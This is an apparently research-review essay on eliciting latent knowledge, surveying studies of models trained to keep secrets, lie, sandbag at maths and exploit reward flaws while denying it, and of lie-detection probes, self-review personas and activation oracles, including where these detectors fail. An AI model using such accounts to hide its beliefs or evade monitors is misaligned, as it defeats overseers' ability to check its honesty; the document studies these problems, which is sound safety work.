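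In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models held the beliefs they had been trained to hold. They asked gender-secret models to translate sentences such as "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where the spelling of the verb depends on the speaker's gender. On questions like this, Cywiński and colleagues' model for female users still assumed the user was a man 23 per cent of the time. The paper reviewed seven families of openly available model organisms and found little evidence of real belief in most of them. Many used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about itself are unreliable. Without any special training, it said it had each of four hidden behaviours on 17.5 to 20 per cent of the relevant questions.

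The team then trained 13 organisms on two newer Qwen models that reason in writing before they answer. They kept only conversations in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief, such as a note that the user is female and that the model should deny knowing this. On new questions, the gender models used the planted gender in 60 per cent of cases with the older Qwen and 78 per cent with the newer one.

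This is better evidence than earlier builders had, but it involves a circularity that Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Proving that a model holds a hidden belief requires a method that reveals it in at least one setting. Every verified organism is therefore one on which some kind of lie detection already works, whereas ARC is worried about models on which no method works yet.

### Lie detectors on trained lies

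Goldowsky-Dill and others built the best-known probe for strategic deception in 2025. They instructed a model to be honest or deceptive, recorded its activations on simple facts, and trained a linear probe to tell the two conditions apart. They reported that it caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers while flagging 1 per cent of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold for flagging an answer from individual words instead of whole answers. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of deceptive answers.

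Later in 2025, Kretschmar and others published Liars' Bench, which tests detectors on models that lie because of a prompt and on models trained to lie. In many settings, this kind of probe did little better than chance, and so did a detector that asks the model unrelated follow-up questions. But some of the labels are doubtful. One setting counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers correctly when not under pressure. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, it disagreed with the key for 34 per cent of the supposed lies and 13 per cent of the honest answers.

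Their own model organisms, which had better-supported labels, gave a similar result. The table shows *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic-deception probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

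A language model that read the organisms' written reasoning reached 0.82 on trained lies, but the builders had selected conversations in which the reasoning revealed the lie. The probes failed partly because the threshold was in the wrong place. The strategic-deception probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, so it often ranked a lie above an honest answer. Fine-tuning itself seems to be the problem for the "did you lie?" probe, which had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when a prompt told an ordinary model to hide the user's gender in the same way.

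Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) reported much better results in *Telling FIBS*. The team at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, trained probes on about 163,000 conversations, half of which contained a falsehood that anyone could identify from the conversation. Their largest probe is a small neural network that reads many layers and words at once. They tested it on lies that nobody could identify from the text, using seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and one of their own. For example, two organisms might deny the same hidden goal in the same words, with only one of them lying.

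On five of the eight organisms, the probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997. Cooney and colleagues' best probes had reached 0.75, although that figure also covers a second base model. The improvement came mainly from more data and a larger probe, not from a new account of how knowledge differs from things that resemble it. We would expect this if a lack of experiments had been limiting progress on this part of the problem.

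But a much simpler method did about as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each organism whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and to denying that it had lied. Across the eight organisms, this method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the large probe. The organisms had learned to deny lying, but the probabilities still indicated when they had lied. A probe's success on these organisms therefore doesn't yet show that it can find anything the output probabilities don't reveal.

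The probe's worst result, 0.63, was on an organism that deliberately does badly at maths in English. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was right and that the model didn't believe it had this goal when they asked. When they put an example of the behaviour in the conversation, the score rose to 0.93. Cooney and colleagues had found that such models reasoned about underperforming on 94 per cent of new maths problems, so a model may hold the belief while doing maths but not when asked about it. That explanation is plausible, but it also shows how easily a builder can blame a low score on the organism.

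Hollinsworth and colleagues' organism raises the same difficulty in a more practical form. It recommends a fictional cloud company to business customers and behaves normally with free users. The probe caught 94 per cent of its false denials to business customers but only 2 per cent of the same denials to free users, so an inspector using it on the free version would miss almost all of them.

### What a planted secret leaves out

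All these tests lack some of the features that make ELK hard. People know the answers, the answers can be stated in human concepts, and in most cases researchers used brief fine-tuning to train the models to hide what they know.

| Test | What researchers put in | Who knows the answer | What is missing from ELK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirky models | Mistakes that appear with "Bob" | Anyone who can do the sums or look up the facts | Cases where informed people are wrong |
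| Measurement tampering | Tampering in the data, but no secret in the model | Anyone who can follow the code or story | Tampering that people cannot understand |
| Secret-keeping models | A word, an instruction or a gender, and a habit of denial | The builders | Knowledge the builders lack, hidden without their help |
| Verified organisms | A hidden belief, with reasoning that shows it | The builders, and anyone who reads the reasoning | Beliefs that no existing method reveals |
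| Censored models | Nothing | People outside the censorship | Knowledge that no human has |

The builders mostly accept this description but disagree about how much it matters. Mallen and colleagues reply that without known answers there would be no way to measure progress. They add that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than people or the model's own output, as long as it makes different mistakes. Roger and colleagues defend a narrower target, detecting tampering, which they think may be considerably easier than eliciting arbitrary knowledge because an AI that tampers will sometimes fail and leave evidence. If so, their benchmark doesn't need to represent all of ELK to be worth solving.

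Cooney and colleagues think it is still plausible that lie detectors could help auditors alongside other tools, which requires only a moderate signal. They consider it far out of reach for a detector to support a stronger claim, such as "there is less than a 5 per cent chance that this model believes it has a dangerous goal".

Other researchers look for secrets they didn't plant. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and others, 2026) proposes using Chinese models that give false answers on politically sensitive subjects. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 90 questions from that paper to test their probes on six models. On all but the smallest model, every type of probe separated clearly false answers from clearly truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. Using censored models is the best answer so far to the complaint that researchers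 trained the models to hide what they know. It doesn't address the other two complaints, since a model from another country could check the answers.

Smith and colleagues accept that detectors trained on simple cases may work on serious ones, but object that nobody can currently check. Failures on planted secrets are therefore easier to interpret than successes. If a method cannot find a user's gender in a model trained to use it, the method is unlikely to find something stranger, provided the model really has a belief about the user's gender. Success may depend on the secret being a human concept, on its being shallowly hidden, or on traces of the fine-tuning.

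More model organisms of the same kind could be built to hide their knowledge more deeply, and Cooney and colleagues suggest training them directly against the detectors. That takes experiments, with no obvious need for a new theory. Ontology mismatch is harder to study this way, because builders have to describe a secret before they can generate the data that teach it, so the secret starts out in human concepts. Nobody has yet proposed a way to plant knowledge that the builders could not put into words and still test whether a probe found it.

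## Does honesty learned on easy questions carry over to hard ones?

ARC rejected its baseline method, which trains a reporter on questions people can answer, because a human simulator would pass the same training. This objection leaves open what training usually produces. Experimenters can measure that by training a model on easy questions or unreliable labels, then scoring it on harder questions whose answers they have held back.

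Somebody has to know the answers to score such a test, so a human simulator, a model that gives the answer a well-informed person would give, can do as well as a model that reports its own knowledge. A high score is evidence of honesty only if a human simulator would have scored lower, and that depends on which human it simulates.

### Easy questions and weak teachers

In *easy-to-hard generalisation*, researchers train a model on tasks people can check and hope it improves on tasks they can't. Peter Hase and three others wrote a 2024 paper on this, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. Canavan and colleagues accept that the approach has improved accuracy on many standard tasks, and they included it in their tests on less convenient tasks.

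Researchers trained a probe only on labelled statements that one number is larger than another, then used it to rank sequences of computer commands. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the probe ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87 per cent of the time. Methods trained on the commands themselves, nearly all of which were safe, did much worse. With the 8-billion-parameter version, the number probe's score fell to 67 per cent. Like most other methods, it also sorted politicians' comments by political leaning instead of factual correctness. A developer could not have predicted from the number statements which of these results to expect.

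Informed people agree on the labels for both the commands and the comments, so a probe for the judgment of a security expert or a fact-checker would have scored at least as well. These tests measure how far a probe generalizes from its training data, but they can't distinguish a direct translator from a simulator of an expert.

In 2023, Burns and others at OpenAI published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which replaces easy questions with a poor teacher. A small model labels the training data, mistakes included, and a larger model learns from those labels. The small model stands in for people, and the large one for an AI that knows more than they do. The usual measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

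(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the large model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 72 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 missing points, or 60 per cent of the gap. The ratio can make a small gain look large. If the teacher scores 78 and the ceiling is 80, a student that scores 79 has recovered half the gap with a gain of one point.

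*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result: strong students corrected some, but not all, of their teachers' errors without seeing the right answers. This bears on ARC's argument that even a few wrong labels favour the simulator, because only the simulator reproduces them. In the example above, the teacher gets 40 per cent of its labels wrong, and the student still doesn't copy them all. Harris and colleagues suggest that this is because networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and for a strong model the right concept may be simpler than a weak model's errors. In support of this, the OpenAI team found that students recovered more of the gap when they were trained on unlabelled material related to the task before seeing the weak labels.

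This test can detect a student that simulates its teacher, since a perfect imitation would recover none of the gap, but it can't detect one that simulates the people who wrote the answer key, which would recover all of it. Human errors may also be easier to learn than a small model's, because a language model is trained on a great deal of text written by people who were wrong. Harris and colleagues point to sycophancy as an undesirable habit that is simple to learn and fits a lot of human feedback.

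### Labels that predict one another

If human labels teach a model human mistakes, one solution is to do without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model label its own training data, then fine-tune it on the result. Their algorithm searches for labels that the model finds *mutually predictable*, meaning that it could guess each label after reading all the others:

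1. Pick a few examples, typically eight, and label them at random.
2. Pick another example and give it whichever label the model considers more probable after reading the examples labelled so far.
3. Resolve contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both labelled correct.
4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, keep it only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.
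5. Repeat, returning now and then to examples that already have a label.

The score is

α × (sum of the log probabilities of all labels, each given the others) − (number of contradictions),

with α usually starting at 50. Suppose there are four examples. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 after reading the other three, the first part of the score is 50 × 4 × ln 0.9, or about −21. If the labels follow no pattern the model recognises and each has a probability of 0.5, it is about −139. Step 4 allows the search to escape from a bad start. With Wen and colleagues' settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61 per cent chance of surviving at the first step, but only about 2 per cent at the thousandth.

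Labelling everything "true" would also make the labels easy to predict, so the score penalizes contradictions. When Wen and colleagues removed that penalty, the search almost always gave every example the same label on one dataset, but rarely did so on another. They consider predictability the more important part of the score. It is a much stricter test than CCS, which only compares the two answers to a single question.

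The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama 3 models fine-tuned on the different labels, and for CCS probes on the same tasks.

| Task | Labels from the search | Labels from people or the answer key | CCS | Which simulator would do as well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 | One of anybody who can do the maths |
| Is this claim true, or a common misconception? | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 | One of a well-informed person |
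| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 | One of a typical group of people, since a majority of four decided the right answer |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 | Not tested | Not one of the five people tested, who scored 60 |

The results looked so good that Wen and colleagues suspected they had trained on the answers by accident. They copied the data into a new file without labels and ran the search again, and one of them reproduced the results separately with different code. They also made sets of labels with as many errors as the search's labels, but placed at random. Models learned less from those, so the search's errors seem to fit how the model represents the task.

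The blog posts are the most interesting case for ELK. A simulator of the people Wen and colleagues recruited would have scored about 60 per cent. That estimate comes from 100 test examples, so chance could have moved it by about 5 points, but not by 20. The search therefore brought out an ability that those people lacked and that their labels could not bring out. It did so partly because the procedure does not reward agreement with people, so it avoids the baseline method's incentive to copy their mistakes.

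This result is still far from worst-case ELK. "Male" and "female" are ordinary human concepts, and the people who wrote the posts had stated their own gender, which gave researchers a record to check against. The result is good evidence that people's accuracy doesn't limit what researchers can get out of a model, but we can learn little from it about a model whose concepts don't match ours.

Wen and colleagues also used their method to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4, without human labels on the training comparisons. On average it matched an assistant trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. But another AI model graded the replies, and a reply that only looked right to it would have scored as well as one that was right. The experiment therefore doesn't separate honesty from simulation.

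### Concepts the model doesn't find salient

The search depends on the wanted concept being *salient*, meaning that the model would readily use it to organise the examples. To show what happens when a concept isn't salient, Wen and colleagues built a task they expected to be impossible. They generated pairs of poems, exactly one of which mentioned the word "sun", and defined that one as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and the search was no more accurate than guessing.

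A labelling based on the word "sun" would have been perfectly consistent, and the model could presumably have predicted it after enough examples. But nothing led the search to it, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. This is an extreme case, since no one could have guessed the rule either. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, adds that people still have to describe the task and have limited control over how the model interprets the description. The basic algorithm also fails on long inputs, because the model has to read many labelled examples at once.

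*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) states the condition mathematically. It defines coherence as the joint probability that a pretrained model assigns to a whole set of behaviours, so the most coherent set is the one that takes the fewest bits to describe using that model. A label with a probability of 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits to record, and one with a probability of 0.5 takes a full bit. Training that favours coherence then works if the model's probabilities are a good approximation to the process that generated the data.

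This is a version of the simplicity hypothesis that Christiano and Burns discussed. The search finds the truth if the truth is the shortest way to describe a good set of labels. In the SmartVault, the labels "the diamond is there" and "the diamond appears to be there" agree unless someone has successfully tampered with the cameras. Both are perfectly consistent, and both could be easy for the model to predict. If appearances are more salient in the model, the search will produce a human simulator even though it uses no human labels.

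Canavan and colleagues observed a milder form of this with comments from a news site. They asked whether each comment was sexually explicit, but nearly every method's answers tracked toxicity at least as closely as explicitness. The exception was a method related to Wen and colleagues' search that uses less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples after reading its own earlier labels. That method also failed on the politicians' comments.

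### Telling the model who is grading

Harris and colleagues keep the flawed human feedback but describe its flaws to the model. In *evaluation-conditioned training*, each training prompt describes the evaluator who will judge the answer. After training, developers write prompts that describe a better evaluator, one that never appeared during training, and hope the model behaves accordingly. Harris and colleagues present the method as a way to elicit what a model knows about an ideal evaluator.

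They tested it on a model that had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was, and a number s set the reward for agreeing with the user:

| User's answer | Reward for calling it right | Reward for calling it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

During training, the evaluator's suggestibility ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. In the test, the prompt described an evaluator with a suggestibility of zero. Models trained without the description, or with shuffled descriptions, were right about half the time. Models trained with the correct descriptions averaged 73.8 per cent accuracy, but this varied greatly from run to run. In six of nine runs, the model learned to respond strongly to the description, and in the other three it remained sycophantic.

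The test is easier than it looks because, when s is below 1, a model earns more reward by pointing out a wrong answer than by agreeing with it. Honesty is therefore already the best-rewarded policy in part of the training range, and the model only has to remain honest as s falls to zero. In the hard version of ELK, no evaluator in training can recognise the best deceptions, however honestly developers describe the evaluator's weaknesses. Keeping s above 1 throughout training would come closer to that situation.

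In another experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on political articles with a progressive or conservative slant, each labelled with its slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. An AI grader rated 64.8 per cent of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8 per cent when the training articles had no labels. Before fine-tuning, the figure was 82.0 per cent. The labels therefore prevented a little under half of the drop. Harris and colleagues treat the figures as a rough indication, because closely related Claude models wrote the training articles and graded the results.

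A human simulator could pass both tests. The method trains the model to predict what a described evaluator will reward. Given a description of an ideal evaluator, the model might use all of its latent knowledge, or it might simulate an unusually careful person. Both approaches give the same answers on one-digit addition. ARC's earlier counterexample, a reporter that simulates the best-informed human possible, applies here almost unchanged.

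### A second persona that reports on the first

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) trains a second persona to review a model's answers without changing the original model. The persona is a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, that stays off while the model answers a user. Researchers then switch it on and add a prompt such as "I should honestly review if I did anything wrong". The persona writes a review that ends in "pass" or "fail". Users and the main model never see the review, so developers can make the persona as suspicious as they like without changing how the main model behaves.

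Dietz and colleagues recognised that training could easily produce a simulator. If a reviewer who only reads the answer could have written every training review, the persona can succeed by imitating that reviewer. To prevent this, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write each task with two sets of background instructions, one neutral and one that tempts the model to misbehave. If the task is to give feedback on a student's essay, the tempting instructions might be not to upset the student. Claude then reviewed the model's answers knowing which instructions had produced each one. The final training set had about 28,000 reviews on 11 topics.

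They tested the persona on a version of Llama 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in its reward system and to deny doing so. For example, the model mentions a country's population in brackets even when this is irrelevant. It never admitted to this when asked to review its own answers. The persona caught 96.6 per cent of the affected answers and passed 95.3 per cent of the clean ones. An ordinary Llama given the same answers caught 46.1 per cent and passed 98.3 per cent.

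The ordinary Llama, which suggests how a simulator of an outside reader would perform, was 72 per cent accurate overall, against 96 per cent for the persona. Some of that difference could come from practice, since the persona had trained on thousands of reviews and the ordinary Llama on none. The written reviews are stronger evidence. They often explained the invented flaw behind an answer, which a reader of the text alone couldn't know, even though the persona's training data contained none of these flaws.

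On ordinary training topics, the evidence is more mixed. Dietz and colleagues swapped the background instructions after the model had answered, so that a neutral answer appeared with tempting instructions and vice versa. This should not mislead a persona that relies only on what the model had been doing. The swap reduced accuracy by 9.2 percentage points when they trained and tested a persona on its own model's answers, and by 4.5 points when they used answers from a different model, about which the persona could have no inside knowledge. They attribute the 4.5 points to shortcuts that any outside reader could use and the other 4.7 to knowledge of the model's own reasoning. They call this split an approximation, and it assumes that the two effects add together.

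The persona was also poor at detecting made-up statistics unless it had trained on them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false, in which case there is no latent knowledge to report. The version that read the main model's original activations did worse, at 85 to 87 per cent, than the version that reprocessed the whole conversation with the adapter on, although Dietz and colleagues had expected the original activations to help.

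The test distinguishes the persona from a simulator of an outside reader, but it can't distinguish the persona from a simulator of an informed insider, because people invented the flaws and could describe them in a sentence.

### Turning activations into text

An *activation oracle* comes closest to the reporter ARC imagined. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a copy of a language model to accept activations as input alongside text. They added the activations at placeholder positions early in the copy's processing, then asked a question such as "Is this statement true?" They trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. These included questions about instructions given to the original model, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activations.

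This is the baseline method with a language model as the reporter, and it carried over surprisingly well. Karvonen and colleagues had never trained their oracles on activations from a fine-tuned model, but they tested them on the secret-keeping models built by Cywiński and colleagues. The oracle found the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that reads activations. The prompts didn't contain the word, so the oracle can't have got it by working out what they said.

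In many other tests, the oracle could have worked out the answer from the text alone. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem *text inversion*. The oracle reconstructs the text the model was reading, then answers as anyone who had read it would. Such an oracle is effectively a human simulator, and the standard training questions reward this behavior because most of their answers follow from the text.

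To make this harder, Bauer and colleagues had Claude split a model's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the later part. The question had to be hard to answer from the earlier text but plausibly answerable from the activations. Training on these questions raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.31, where guessing scores 0, and further changes raised it to 0.44. They describe the gains in capability as marginal.

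In one test, the question was why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. An oracle given activations from 50 positions answered better than the same model given the full text, but still scored only 2.1 out of 5. Oracles also invent details, though asking repeatedly helps. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 47 per cent of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94 per cent were right, but fewer than a fifth of the cases remained.

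In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out that any oracle trained on questions with known answers has to generalise to questions whose answers are unknown. Their method doesn't need known answers. One network describes an activation in words, another rebuilds the activation from the description, and training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. The rebuilt activations capture 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

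Many entrants in ARC's 2022 contest had proposed something very similar, and ARC's counterexample was a reporter that hides a code in its answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that their objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or even related to the activation's content. In practice, they kept the descriptions readable by starting from summaries written by Claude and penalizing large departures from the networks' initial behaviour.

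The descriptions were informative enough to help investigators. For example, they suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian because it had classified the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the team to faulty training data. In another case, Claude was about to use "rabbit" as a rhyme. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's computation. At a high enough strength, this changed the rhyme about half the time. So the description had captured something the model used, not just something a reader might have guessed.

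But the descriptions also include false details, such as naming a king whom the text never mentions. Reconstruction also rewards the describing network for reporting the input, because the model computed its activations from that text. A description that closely repeated the text would help to rebuild the activations whether or not it revealed what the model had concluded. When descriptions indicate that Claude privately suspects a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't check them against Claude's actual beliefs. They can only show that such descriptions appear more often in tests than in real conversations, and less often when they make a test more realistic. A network that reported how much the text would look like a test to a person could produce the same pattern.

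Demand for these tools is growing because models increasingly solve problems without writing their reasoning down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain networks completely to safety work with nearer-term benefits. In December 2026, the team judged that translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some production monitors on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Some errors are acceptable in a monitor if people can investigate what it flags, but the SmartVault's owner might have only the translation as evidence.

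## Are today's models strong enough to test the hard case?

In nearly all the experiments so far, somebody could have answered the questions without the model. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues gave this kind of limitation as a reason to work on theory, which they argued could make progress on questions that were "hard to test empirically with modern ML because models are too weak". They also worried that once models were strong enough to make experiments straightforward, there might be little time before people urgently needed a solution.

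To test the hard case, a model has to know things that its overseers don't and, for ontology mismatch, represent them in concepts that don't correspond to the overseers' own. Today's models meet the first requirement in several fields, but it is much less clear whether any of them meets the second.

### Right answers that experts marked wrong

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes that the proofs come with code for Lean, a program that checks every step mechanically. This is a stricter check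 than mathematics journals normally require.

In one example from physics, experts were confident and wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists, each with an answer that was easy to verify but hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them when it could search the web. The graders at first thought it had made errors in several more. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

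If those first grades had been training rewards, they would have penalised right answers and favoured a model that gave whatever answer the specialist believed. The answer key was a real example of a problem ARC had described using invented labelling errors. But known techniques could solve the problems being graded, and the specialists had overlooked something they could understand, since they recognised their mistakes once someone pointed them out.

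The gap was wider in October 2026, when OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that some came with Lean certificates but that almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs. For a while, the only good reason to believe the certified theorems was that a machine had checked them.

Models are therefore no longer too weak to test the case of facts that people happen not to know. If Christiano and colleagues were right about the timing, the short period they described may already have begun.

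### Telling the truth apart from expert opinion

A model that simulates whoever wrote the answer key would pass most ELK experiments. Mathematics and the experimental sciences offer a way round this problem. In mathematics, people may be unable to judge an answer when the model gives it, but learn later from a proof checker whether it was right. In the experimental sciences, they can learn this from a later measurement.

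A proof checker can also produce answer keys in bulk. In *LeanPRM* (2026), a model writes each step of a proof both in ordinary language and in Lean. Lean checks the formal steps, and the results become labels for the matching ordinary-language steps. This produced 10,634 labelled proofs, with about 152,000 labelled steps, without human labelling.

Experts often guess new theorems correctly before they are proved, so the best test questions are the ones experts get wrong. Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident that computers could in principle multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers in about n² steps. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson reported that OpenAI had proved the best possible figure is about n to the power 2.25. A reporter that simulated those colleagues would have given the wrong answer.

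The same reporter would have been right about a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. According to *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026), the conjecture rules out a class of quantum speed-ups that most experts already doubted. The table compares these two results with three from October.

| Question | What experts expected | Answer | Would it expose a simulator of experts? |
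|---|---|---|---|
| Can computers multiply n-by-n grids in about n² steps? | Many were extremely confident that they could | No | Yes |
| Can a quantum computer efficiently perform any operation on its qubits, given the right source of yes-or-no answers? | Most expected not | Yes | Yes |
| Is the Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, true? | They disagreed | Yes | Only weakly |
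| Is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture true? | Most doubted the speed-ups it rules out | Yes | No |
| Can programs with very little memory do without random numbers? | Hardly anyone doubted it | Yes | No |

The closest existing resource for measurements is a Scale Labs benchmark of 405 questions about the outcomes of experiments published after March 2025. According to *SciPredict AI Research Scientist*, human experts got about 20 per cent right and the models between 14 and 26 per cent. An ELK test needs a measured expert baseline like this one. But a model that is wrong about three-quarters of the time has little knowledge to elicit, so the questions would become useful only with much more accurate models.

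### A possible experiment

An ELK experiment in mathematics could go as follows. This is a proposal, and no published study appears to have carried it out.

1. Collect several hundred unsettled mathematical statements. A separate team settles them with a strong AI and a proof checker, and keeps the answers from everyone who works on the reporter.
2. Ask a panel of experts whether each statement is true.
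3. Train a reporter on a model's activations, using only statements that the experts can judge for themselves.
4. Train a second model to predict the panel's answers. This baseline plays the part of the human simulator.
5. Run both on the sealed statements, then open the answer key and compare them on the statements the panel got wrong.

Suppose the panel is right about 140 of 200 statements and wrong about 60. A perfect simulator of the panel would also get 140 right, but none of the 60 that the panel got wrong. A reporter that gets 150 right, including 40 of those 60, has information that the panel lacked, even though its total is only slightly higher. Tossing a coin would get about 30 of the 60 right, give or take 4. The comparison with a coin is necessary because a simulator that makes random mistakes will sometimes be right where the panel is wrong.

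The answer key must have no influence on training. Wen and colleagues came closest to this design with their blog posts, but that test used an ordinary human concept and didn't read activations.

The model must also know the answer when the reporter reads its activations, which may be hard to establish. A model that can prove a theorem after hours of work may have no idea at first whether the theorem is true. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes work by Cencerrado and others, who used a probe to predict, before a model began to answer, whether its answer would be correct. The probe beat chance on trivia but did worse on mathematical reasoning. Researchers could instead read the activations after the model has worked on a statement, and check that the model uses what it has found, for example to choose correctly between looking for a proof and looking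 for a refutation.

If the model then gives the right answer, there is nothing to elicit. The subtitle of *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) is "Mostly Not", which is a reason not to assume that activations hold more than the output. To make the model's answers differ from its knowledge, researchers could train it to answer as the panel would while still letting it use the truth in its proofs. This would give them a quirky model with knowledge that its builders lack.

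A practical obstacle is that outside researchers can read activations only in models with public weights. In Chandra and colleagues' test, the two open-weight models solved 27 and 21 of the 50 problems when they could search the web, which is enough for a useful pilot study in physics. Testing the models that settle decades-old conjectures would require the companies that own them to run the experiment or give outsiders access. Each question is also useful only until its result is public. After that, experts know the answer and later models may learn it in training.

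### What AlphaZero taught grandmasters

A model can reach superhuman answers with ordinary human concepts, so theorems and calculations provide little evidence about ontology mismatch. Chess provides more direct evidence. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

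They chose positions on which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed, then compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations along which positions in the preferred line score higher than positions in the rejected lines. To keep each concept simple, they looked for directions that use few activations.

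The researchers then filtered the concepts in two steps. First, they used example positions to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero, and kept the concept only if that version then chose better moves in new examples. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then checked whether each remaining concept was easier to build from patterns in AlphaZero's own games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

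Four top grandmasters tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards. All four improved, the most from 0 to 42 per cent and the least from 38 to 44. The study had no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, so some of the gain may come from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

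In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a sensible square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the enemy king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness made a queen sacrifice possible later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster studying it found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed AlphaZero's move in a puzzle afterwards.

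Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from human players mainly in its priorities. Human players learn rules of thumb that influence which ideas they consider, such as bringing the king to safety early, while AlphaZero has no such habits. Its new concepts were also strongly linked to familiar ones such as space and king safety. This is a mild form of ontology mismatch, which a strong player can sometimes overcome with a few examples.

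The method could not have found the messier kind of mismatch that worries ARC most, because it looks only for single directions and discards any candidate that another network cannot learn from AlphaZero. The discarded candidates are not evidence of alien concepts either, since some may apply to only one position.

ELK also needs translation in the opposite direction, from the machine's concepts to the human's, and here the study's results are more encouraging. To validate their method, Schut and colleagues used labelled examples to look for human concepts in AlphaZero. In one late layer, the directions they found worked in 99 per cent of new cases for the presence of particular pieces, 92 per cent for strategic themes, and 76 per cent for concepts from Stockfish, another chess program. For pieces, ten examples often worked almost as well as the full set.

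AlphaZero learned without any human commentary, yet a simple probe on its activations can detect much of what human players talk about. This partly answers Christiano's doubt about knowledge that a model never connects to language. But the labels covered positions that people or other programs could already judge, so the result doesn't show whether the probe remains accurate on positions that AlphaZero judges better than they can.

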